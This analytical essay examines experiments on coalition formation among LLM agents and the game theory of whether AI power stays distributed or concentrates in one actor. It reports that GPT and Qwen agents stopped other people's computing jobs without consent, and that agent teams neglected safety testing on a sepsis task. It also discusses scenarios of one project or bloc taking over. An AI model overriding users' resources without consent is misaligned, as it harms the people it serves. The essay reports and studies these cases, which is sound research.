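Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran the experiment most relevant to coalition stability. They gave six agents scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and let them form groups to answer questions. The agents ran on three models, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. These models date from the first half of 2024 and are several generations old by late 2026.

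A group's skill is the best score that any member has in each of the three subjects, averaged over the subjects. Its worth is this skill minus a coordination cost, which for k members is

0.15 × k^1.3

so the cost per member rises as the group grows. The members share the worth equally and can't pay each other.

In each round, one agent could move to another group or go off alone. A run ended when no agent would move, or after 30 rounds. The six agents faced 200 questions twice under each of six conditions, for a total of 2,400 runs.

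| How the agents chose | Runs that ended stable | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% |
| Greedy rule (join the group with the highest payoff now) | 52.1% | 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority vote over several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

Under the structured prompt, an agent considers the members' skills, where those skills overlap or leave gaps, how well the group is likely to perform, and how much effort coordination would take before it states a preference. Runs with this prompt ended stable 82.3% of the time with four agents and 57.2% of the time with ten.

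Guo and colleagues use "stable" to mean Nash-stable, meaning that no single agent would rather join another existing group or be alone. The core differs because agents can also leave together, and an agent can't join a group that doesn't want it.

In the three-lab example with pairs worth 70, an equal split is Nash-stable because a lab that leaves alone gets nothing, but it isn't in the core because two labs gain by leaving together.

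An arrangement can also be in the core without being Nash-stable. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, but each gets 0.32 if they pair up. The weak agent wants to join the strong one when they are apart, and the strong one wants to leave when they are paired, so neither arrangement is Nash-stable. Staying apart is still in the core because the strong agent would never agree to form the pair.

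The 73.2% figure therefore does not show how many of the groupings a pair or a trio could have broken up. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure and acknowledges that it covers only departures by single agents. It also attributes the figure to groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, although Guo and colleagues report it for groups of 6 and never tested groups of 16.

### Agents that would have earned more alone

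Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents. They report what the first pair and the full group are worth, and conclude that the full group costs too much to coordinate. They don't report what the agents would get alone, but it follows from the same formula:

| Group | Worth | Each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Second agent alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
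| Third agent alone | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First and second | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| First and third | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Second and third | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent does best alone, so there is nothing to gain from pooling.

By the published formula and scores, each of the six agents in the experiment would get at least 0.51 alone, at most about 0.19 in any pair, and less in any larger group. Here too, the only stable arrangement by either definition is for all six to stay alone, yet the average group had 2.1 members. Guo and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy.

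In one run presented as a success, a lone agent joined two others because it expected their combined skill to be 0.83, compared with 0.72 alone. By the formula, its payoff fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Even if the combined skill had risen to 0.83, the agent would have received only 0.07. The agents then settled into an arrangement that counted as stable.

Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent about each possible move three times and taking the majority answer. So 73.2% is the share of runs in which the agents said they would stay, whether or not they would have gained by leaving. One of the paper's main findings is that, across the conditions, stability rises almost linearly with how often agents give the same answer to the same question. The test makes this less surprising, because an agent that answers consistently is more likely to repeat in the final check its last-round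 choice to stay.

The agents may have misjudged their payoffs. The structured prompt directs their attention to complementary strengths, which could make joining look better than it is. A company that calculated the payoffs itself would withdraw its agent from such a pool, so a group that lasts because its agents miscalculate may break up once their owners look at the results.

Agents may also stay in a coalition because they give weight to the other members' payoffs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that language-model agents with the option to cooperate consider other agents' payoffs as well as their own. Similar agents drift towards maximizing the total payoff, but very unequal agents don't reach the highest possible total.

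Some pools would hold together if their agents gave a little weight to the total payoff. In the example with pairs worth 70, two agents that leave gain 1⅔ each, but the total falls from 100 to 70. An agent that puts a weight of about 5% on the total and the rest on its own payoff has no reason to leave. A pool of such agents could last even with an empty core. But a company may not want its agent to give up profit to benefit competitors, and it can change the agent's instructions.

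### Three parties and a vote

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three agents each represented a group and tried to get it the best payoff. One agent made a single final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

GPT-4.1 played two versions each of 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, under each voting rule. Each game had eight plans, only one of which left all three groups better off than the fallback. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and one group lost points in all 15. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

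Majority rule lets any two agents act without the third, as pairs can in the three-lab example, and the agents did so. Unanimity gives each agent a veto, so two agents can't impose a loss on the third. A plan that every group preferred to the fallback was available each time, but the agents failed to agree on it in 22 of 24 cases.

A second experiment, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, shows how such deals fail. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second agent asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, but the first agent offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second agent vetoed that offer, so all three groups got the fallback. By asking for too much, the first agent ended up with 10 points less than the second agent's plan would have given it.

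That failed offer was worth 181 points in total, 12 more than the plan the second agent wanted. If the groups could have paid each other, they could have adopted the offer and split the points 55, 62 and 64, giving each group 4 more than under the second agent's plan. Ali's games didn't allow payments, so the agents had no way to reach this outcome.

In all 60 games of the final experiment, the agent that stood to lose asked for a plan that helped everyone, but only 6 games ended in agreement on such a plan. The number rose to 31 when the agent making the offer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. That is still only about the level of chance, since two of the four plans helped everyone and an agent picking at random would have proposed one of them half the time.

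Ali didn't run the games with people, but cites earlier experiments which found that requiring unanimity can delay agreement among three people too. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), a laboratory study of three-person bargaining under majority rule, finds that people divide the money more equally as the game becomes more complex. It also describes two earlier experiments with unequal fallbacks. In a single-round game, proposers slightly favoured the partner with the lowest fallback, and in a game with no fixed end, they more often excluded the player with the higher one. Both tendencies are what the theory would suggest. Nobody can yet say whether language models respond to complexity as people do, because the games each has played differ too much to compare.

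Two-party bargaining goes more smoothly. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two models. The agents reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of free-form negotiations, and in every negotiation where they had to follow a fixed protocol of offers and replies. But when three agents had to divide resources, only 4.2% of trials succeeded, and Albayaydh and Zhao treat that experiment as a failure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how two agents, a buyer and a supplier, divide a surplus with the division that game theory predicts. It warns that the shares depend on the prompts, so they don't measure a model's natural bargaining style. Neither set of two-party results really tests the core, because only two agents are bargaining.

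### Alliances without contracts

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and compete for territory on a map of Europe. The rules don't enforce promises, and one player's gain is another's loss, so members of an alliance have reasons to leave it.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play 20 matches as France against the same opponents. Larger models scored higher on average, and models with 24 billion parameters scored lowest. The other players' attitude to a model usually worsened as the model's army grew, but OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even while it dominated the board. If the weaker players share an interest in uniting against the leader, a leading model that stays on good terms with them may prevent a blocking coalition and so keep its lead more easily.

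*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models persuade each other in Diplomacy, so it has the human baseline that most of this research lacks. It covers tactics and success in the game, but not whether the models' alliances last longer or break up sooner than theory predicts. That would be hard to show in Diplomacy because nobody has quantified what each possible alliance is worth at each point in a match.

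The agents in *Digital Pantheon* (2026) represent political parties forming a coalition government. The largest party's agent acts as broker, drafts an agreement over four rounds and judges whether the parties have reached a consensus. The agents are instructed to seek consensus and have no payoff to divide, so an agreement is little evidence of whether a party would gain by walking out.

### Dividing the credit

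*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents work out what each has added and negotiate payments based on the Shapley value. In the simplest test, one agent can pull a lever at a cost of 1, which lets the other through a door for a reward of 10. To split the gain evenly, the second agent would have to pay the first 5.5, leaving each with 4.5.

The agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3, consistently failed without negotiation and succeeded only some of the time with ordinary negotiation. When they reasoned before acting about whether their choices would help or harm each other, they cooperated, but the first to reach an agreement could take too much. When they also calculated their contributions afterwards, the payments came close to an even split. Any payment between 1 and 10 would have left both agents better off than doing nothing, so the method mainly helped them settle on one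 stable division out of many.

A second test had four agents fight a powerful opponent. Each attack earned an agent 2 points, while protecting or healing the others earned only 0.5. With ordinary negotiation, the agents attacked too much and neglected protection. With the full method, they shared the protective work and benefited from it, because the team earned a common reward for winning quickly with few losses.

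The third test was a simulated software company. When it built a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, although that role contributed 5–12% by a standard project-management measure. The programmer and the reviewer together received 37% for a contribution of 42–65%. Rewards closely matched contributions for most roles, as Hua and colleagues say, but the programmer and reviewer did nearly all the coding and fixed all the bugs. They might have left if they could have sold the program without the others, but the experiment fixed the team, so they did not have that option.

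### Groups that fail although nobody leaves

Agents that stay together may still produce much less from their pooled resources than they could. When several people share a resource, one agent can act for all of them, or each person can have their own agent on a team. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 scenarios, using up to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

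In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose members could message each other achieved 30%, and a team without messaging achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their members acted. When teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Some agents also took over the shared budget. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such takeovers usually had a higher total than other runs of the same scenario.

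The other settings had similar problems:

- Four agents had to merge software changes before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value and a single agent over 90%.
- Agents for 17 to 52 callers booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. They often offered patients a later date or a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment.
- Agents placed group orders and bookings for several people. They honoured one person's specific request about half as often as a single agent did, often because an agent checked out before it had read the message.

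These losses matter for the core because v(S) should measure what a group actually secures. In the three-lab example, where each pair is worth 60, the pool must be worth at least 90 to keep every pair from leaving. If poor coordination among three agents cuts its worth from 100 to 85 while pairs still produce 60, the core is empty. The agents would then break up a pool that would be stable if it were better run.

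Most of the failures had a remedy. Teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they were given an additional lead agent, which had no jobs of its own but ranked jobs by value and told the others what to do. In the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. For group orders, a check that blocked the purchase until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs. But competing companies might not trust a lead agent that any one of them controlled.

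The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' study couldn't leave with their own share of the budget. If they could have, the people whose jobs the GPT and Qwen agents stopped would have had good reason to take their money elsewhere.

Shared rules can also change what agents ask for. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, and the system limited each request to 30. When self-interested agents that needed less than 30 could see the limit, they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to ask for exactly 30. The effect is small, but publishing a maximum may encourage a pool's members to claim it. Some agents told to maximize the total also asked for more than their own task needed because they considered the whole group's needs, which made the division of capacity less efficient.

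### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

A group can fail even when its members share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied such teams in *Aligning AI Teams*. A manager agent divided a task among eight programmer agents, and all nine ran on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both.

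A team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance alone, or in a team on another task, therefore doesn't predict how safely a team will act.

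Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it would miss patients. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender.

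Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

An AI agent that does less than its share in a pool may be doing exactly what it was assigned, rather than free-riding, while nobody handles the remaining work. Larger rewards would do little to fix that. A pact between developers that leaves safety checks to their agents could fail in the same way, even if no member gains from the failure.

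Neither study tests whether members would break an agreement when doing so would benefit them. The agents in Paliskara and colleagues' study had competing interests but could not leave an agreement, while those in Srinivasan and colleagues' study had no competing interests. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

### A test of the core

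A proper test needs a game whose core is known to be empty, and a similar one whose core isn't. Any group of agents must be free to leave, and the agents must be able to pay each other. They also need repeated rounds, so that an agent left out of a deal can make a better offer. The existing experiments each lack at least one of these:

| Experiment | Leaving | Payments | Repeated rounds | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
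| Guo and colleagues | One agent at a time | No | Yes | Pooling never pays |
| Ali, majority rule | Any two can outvote the third | No | One final offer | No payments to test it with |
| Hua and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Not varied |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Yes | No money | Yes | Worth of alliances unknown |
| Paliskara and colleagues | No | No | Yes, within a run | Not defined |

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had three agents play the same game for ten rounds, but they couldn't form coalitions or pay each other. No published experiment appears to have let language-model agents do both while repeatedly playing a game with an empty core.

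An inexpensive experiment could test whether the core predicts what agents do. Three agents would divide 100 points in each of 20 rounds, and any two could leave for that round and split a smaller amount, set at 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90 points in different games. If the core predicts their behavior, the three should usually stay together when a pair can get 50 or 60 points, and split up much more often at 70 or above. If they stay together equally often at 60 and 90, something else must be keeping them together.

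Experiments should also test agents of unequal strength, since they seem less inclined to maximize the total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contains a suitable game. Two strong agents are worth 10 each alone and a weak one is worth 4. The strong pair is worth 26, each mixed pair 16, and all three together 36. The core isn't empty, because giving every agent and every pair at least what they could get on their own takes only 30. If each mixed pair were worth 24 instead, the three pairs would add up to 74. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so satisfying them all would take half of that, or 37. The core would then be empty, although all three together would still produce more than any other arrangement.

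In half the games, the experimenter should show the agents exactly what each would get from every offer. If agents leave coalitions much more often when they can see these figures, they stayed in the other games because they miscalculated. If they still stay, they probably care about the others or about being fair. People should play the same games for comparison, and the experimenter should judge stability by the points the agents could have earned, not by asking them whether they are content.

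## Many AI powers or one

AI power could end up with several independent actors (a multipolar outcome) or with a single actor or bloc (a concentrated outcome). Whether coalitions last does not by itself determine which of these happens. It seems that no bloc could hold together long enough to dominate if coalitions are fragile, and that the strongest would take over if they last, but each conclusion depends on several premises, any of which could be false.

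### Two arguments

The argument that fragile coalitions keep power spread out runs as follows:

1. No single actor is stronger than all the others combined, so only a coalition could dominate. This fails if one actor holds more than half of whatever decides the contest.
2. In any coalition large enough to dominate, some members gain by leaving. This holds if the core is empty, as in the three-lab example when a pair is worth more than 66⅔ or a member can leave with more than a third of the pool's value.
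3. Members that leave can still compete. They need their own chips, or a supplier that the coalition doesn't control.
4. None of the pieces can then dominate. This depends on how strong the largest piece is compared with all the others combined.

How concentrated AI power is depends heavily on whether firms or governments count as the actors. US firms control nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute and China has 15%, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. If the US government directed those firms as a single actor, it would have most of the world's AI compute without any coalition.

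The argument that one bloc forms and stays has five premises:

1. Pooling has growing returns, so each new member adds at least as much as the one before. The game is then convex and its core is never empty.
2. A member that leaves gets little. In a pool of n equal members, it must keep no more than 1/n of the pool's value.
3. Outsiders can't form an equally strong bloc. This depends on whether the bloc controls something they need, such as chips, or has tied up their suppliers with exclusive contracts.
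4. The bloc's lead grows faster than its technology spreads.
5. The bloc acts as one, and no group of members can stop it. (AI agents that merged into a single successor would meet this condition.)

With growing returns, each newcomer adds more than the last, so the members should admit everyone. But the three founders in the example of nine labs refused a fourth member because it would have competed with them. The argument therefore applies best to members that become more capable by pooling resources but also want to stay ahead of outsiders, as rival states might.

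Fragile coalitions can also end in one winner, and a durable coalition can preserve several powers:

| | Several powers remain | One power remains |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions break up | Members that leave take enough with them to compete | A leader defeats its divided rivals one at a time |
| A coalition lasts | Members keep each other in check | Members act as one and shut outsiders out |

Suppose three states have powers of 45, 30 and 25, and the stronger side wins any conflict. Together, the two weaker states have 55, which is enough to hold off the leader. If they fall out, the leader can defeat each separately. They are especially likely to fall out if the winner takes all, because they then have the most to fight over.

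A pact to slow down can last and keep its members independent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two equally advanced firms can hold each other to a safe pace without either one gaining control of the other or pulling ahead.

### Alliances that can expel their own members

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study alliances whose members can turn on each other. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise. Any group with more than half of the alliance's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. The survivors share control in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants above all to survive, and then wants the other survivors to have as little combined power as possible.

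Suppose three labs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total power, so they can expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and expel the weaker. The weaker lab therefore refuses to help expel the third, and all three stay together.

If a fourth lab with a power of 10 is added, the total is 22, and the three smaller labs have 12 of it. They remove the largest lab, knowing that the three will then stay together. The largest lab can't save itself by offering some of them a better deal, because it would have more than half of the power in any group with one or two of them and could expel its partners later. If it had a power of 13, however, it would be stronger than the other three combined and could expel them all.

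In general, an alliance lasts if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to expel the rest and able to last by itself. This gives a simple pattern for labs of nearly equal power:

- One lab lasts, but two don't, because the slightly stronger one expels the other.
- Three last, because only a pair could expel the third and no pair lasts.
- Four, five or six don't last, because some three of them can expel the others.
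- Seven last, because expelling anyone takes four, five or six, and none of those groups lasts.

The next stable size is 15, and each stable size is twice the previous one plus one. If the labs were exactly equal, ties would change this pattern, since neither member of a pair could expel the other. Six nearly equal labs would shrink to three, but eight would shrink only to seven, so small changes in membership can greatly change how many powers survive.

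Requiring a larger majority doesn't always protect members. Suppose three labs have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and expelling one takes more than two thirds of the total. The two stronger labs have 9 of the 12 units, enough to expel the weakest. They expel it because neither could then expel the other, since the strongest would have only 56% of the remaining power.

### How well the model fits AI

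The assumption that nobody can make binding promises fits rival states better than companies, which can sue each other. But binding promises don't necessarily protect everyone. If labs 3 and 4 could promise never to turn on each other, they could safely expel lab 5, which would raise lab 3's share of control from 25% to 43% and lab 4's from 33% to 57%. AI agents that can prove how they will behave might make such promises easily.

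The assumption that power stays fixed is a poor one for AI. Suppose lab 5's power grows by 20% a year and the other two labs' by 10%. After four years, lab 5 is stronger than the other two combined and can expel both. An alliance of three that looks stable today may therefore break up once one member outgrows the other two combined.

It is also hard to expel a member in the model's sense. A lab dropped from a research pool keeps its chips, its staff and whatever it has copied. If three smaller labs shut out a lab with a power of 10, its power would still be 10. States can do more, for example by cutting off a rival's chip supply. The model fits best inside a joint project with shared data centres, where members who lose access lose most of what they had.

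*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a similar worry. Suppose 100 people control equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a trading bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If people foresee this, they may prefer that no bloc outgrows anyone.

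The expulsion model is less comforting. With nearly equal powers, a bloc of 51 wouldn't last, because 31 of its members could expel the other 20 and then stay together. A bloc of 63 would last, because expelling anyone would take a group of 32 to 62 members, and no group of that size lasts. The fear of later expulsions makes the bloc larger, but 37 people are still shut out.

Forethought suggests that members might form a bloc despite the risk of a split because they accept that risk, share an ideology, or can use AI to make credible commitments. A single country could also outgrow the rest of the world without fear of a split, because its government can stop regions from breaking away. This last argument is convincing as long as the government keeps control of the companies that build the AI. Shared ideology seems a weaker reason, since allies who agree about democracy can still disagree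 about who should profit.

### Can a lead become dominance?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow its holder to dominate the world completely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain such a lead even if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. The argument had three main steps:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 30 years would several times have been enough for one country to conquer the rest of the world.
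2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would be enough.
3. A project could keep a lead of that length by hiding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones.

Kokotajlo thought that uniting the other projects to deny the leader their research would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. A coalition that succeeded would also be "just another project", so one project would still dominate.

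Paul Christiano, whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo had taken as a starting point, replied that such a coalition would look much like the world economy. Projects already pay to use each other's private discoveries. A leader that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can afford less compute and falls behind the projects that trade. Christiano also thought AI progress depends more on compute, energy and data than on a few brilliant researchers.

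Kokotajlo answered that investors or governments could support a secretive leader for several years. He added that a coalition as open as the world economy couldn't keep its discoveries from the leader, so a few people would have to control the coalition. He expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength. Christiano accepted that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could.

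Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a coalition. If labs pool their research under one board, their success concentrates power, as Kokotajlo says, but the success of thousands of firms that merely trade with each other does not. AI developers in 2026 look more like the trading firms Christiano describes, since they rent chips from a rival's parent company and sell access to most of their best models.

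Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose each project gains 10 new ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the second project gains 30 ideas in less than four months. The leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead.

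If every project makes all its own discoveries, the time gap between them stays the same, as with two cars that accelerate along the same road three seconds apart. But if most of the leader's new ideas are public, say 90%, they also speed up its rivals, so a seven-month gap between developers would probably shrink.

Kokotajlo still thought a company that did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. It might do so by taking control of a government instead of fighting one. The fragility argument would not apply in that case, because the company would not need a coalition of equals.

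Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that a lead brings dominance. A small lead may not be enough, since an AI at level 30 might defeat rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. Rivals can also close the gap by distilling or stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three out of five, while only level five would reliably stop a determined state. A state that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

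Forethought's essay on economic growth describes a slower route to dominance. If larger economies grow faster, a small initial lead becomes a large one. Its simplest model gives an economy that starts at Y₀ the output

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

at time t, where k sets the speed of growth. Suppose a bloc starts with 55% of world output and everyone else trades together with 45%. By the time the bloc has grown tenfold, it has 76% of world output. Once it has grown a hundredfold, it has 96%.

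The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading together. But the United States and its allies together have more than half. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

That effort is itself a pact to hold back, and it has a free-rider problem because each company or ally would profit by selling technology outside the bloc. A government can forbid its own companies to make such sales, but among allies, each government has to restrain its companies for the benefit of the others, and the bloc may contain many companies that want to sell.

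A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would drop sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless the others attacked it or cut off its trade. Using AI researchers could prevent leaks through spies and departing employees, but customers could still distill any model that the country sold.

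On present evidence, a company is unlikely to keep a lead large enough to dominate while it sells its models and buys chips from others. A group of states that controlled the chip supply and restricted access to its best models would have a much better chance. The danger of one power dominating is greatest if AI research becomes both much faster and much easier to keep secret.

### Combining the Western projects

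Some people want Western countries to pool their AI development. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with considerable uncertainty, that merging all the Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good. A single project would have no Western competitor to expose its misconduct or offer its customers an alternative. China might also speed up in response, so the race could continue even after the merger.

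Rising training costs won't necessarily force such a merger. If training costs 100 and the market is worth 250, two projects can split the revenue equally and still make a profit of 25 each. But a single project would make 150, so merging would raise their combined profit by 100, and by even more if competition had lowered their prices. Forethought points out that antitrust law is an obstacle to such a monopoly. A government that wanted one national project could remove that obstacle.

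### A multinational consortium

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to allow only an international laboratory to train the most capable models. One is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have the sole right to use more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model. That is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so today's frontier developers would have to hand over their main work.

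If countries could enforce such a limit, MAGIC would be stable because members that left could not build a frontier model. A country with its own chips could still leave and ignore the limit, especially if it took the consortium's methods. MAGIC would replace the existing frontier developers with one, so whether power stayed distributed would depend entirely on who controlled the laboratory.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed plan, modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had argued that AGI, like satellite communications, would have mainly commercial uses. Under the 2026 plan, the project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands,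 Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the votes, and the members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

The expulsion model shows why the voting rules matter. With 52% of the equity, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text mentions only the votes. Companies could buy up to 23% of the equity without getting votes. If they bought the full 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. It could then make major decisions alone under the draft treaty text.

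Physical safeguards would give the other founders more protection. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches, and decrypting the model weights would take six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need five partners to run a model it had seized. But six other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States and run the model on the computers outside it.

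The United States would be the member best able to leave and continue alone. If it left, it would mainly lose access to chip-making equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and other founders. But the plan leaves Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, so the founders would not fully control the chip supply that is supposed to hold them together.

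Countries outside the project would get access to some models and a share of the profits if they did not train frontier models. Those that refused would lose AI-related trade. Such payments and penalties can make a pact to hold back self-enforcing. But China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 1% of the equity as a non-member, which seems far too little to make it give up its own frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stronger penalty alongside a project led by the United States and its allies. Countries without certified AI regulation would be barred from importing advanced chips.

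In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if AI then improved extremely fast. They want several democracies to run it so that they can restrain each other. In their simple model, each country's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If four leaders have to cooperate to take over, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

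This risk estimate assumes that each leader's ambitions are independent of the others'. It also depends on how many countries a takeover requires. If the United States could take over alone with its 52% of the votes, the risk would be 20%. A multinational project therefore needs real vetoes to keep power divided among its members.

Adding founders may make the project safer from its own members, but it also makes the project harder for outsiders to resist. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a group of governments with the whole chip supply chain would have fewer strong opponents than one government. If the vetoes failed, whoever took control would have more power than a national project could have given them.

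Other proposals leave the existing developers separate. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people around the world own shares in the companies that develop AGI. Shareholders abroad would then lose money if their own governments sabotaged those companies, but they would depend on the host country not to seize their shares. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo and others propose in "AI 2040" that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other. That would preserve two powers if each could detect the other racing in secret early enough to respond.

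### A joint project by mid-sized economies

Countries other than the United States and China could also build frontier AI together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls them "AI bridge powers" and argues that they could develop competitive models if they pooled their computing power, talent and data. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* summarizes the plan, in which members would train a model together and then each run their own copy.

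Sharing a fixed cost is a good basis for a stable coalition. Suppose a training run costs 90 and the model is worth 50 to each country that gets it. One country alone wouldn't pay for the run, two would gain 10 between them, and three would gain 60. Each new member adds more than the last, so the game is convex and the core isn't empty.

If a member leaves with a copy of the model, that is less of a problem for a coalition of countries than for one of competing labs, because every country is supposed to get a copy. A country that stops paying keeps the old model but can't count on getting the next one. The members could also use federated learning to keep their data within their own borders.

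The larger threat comes from American and Chinese developers, which can offer members something better. In the example, an equal split gives each country 20. If an American company offers each of them a model worth 25 after paying for it, keeping all three in the project would take 75, and they have only 60 to share. An offer to just one country wouldn't break up the project, because the other two could pay that country 25 and still keep 17.5 each. How much the members value independence therefore matters as much as the cost of the training run. A country that fears losing access to a foreign model in a crisis will value the American offer less.

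It is less certain that the project could build a model worth 50 to each member. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI compute. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, about as many as Google rents from SpaceX under a single lease. According to the article on the OECD site, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have already moved to the United States and may not want to return.

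If the project succeeded, it would add a third major AI power without requiring the other two to stop. It would probably replace few independent competitors, since most of its members couldn't afford frontier training alone. But a coalition strong enough to build its own model would have more power to bargain with the United States. Forethought's plan for an international project suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating to join the American project. Among other threats, they could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI". If the threat worked, they would not become a third power, and the American project would gain their chips, money and researchers.
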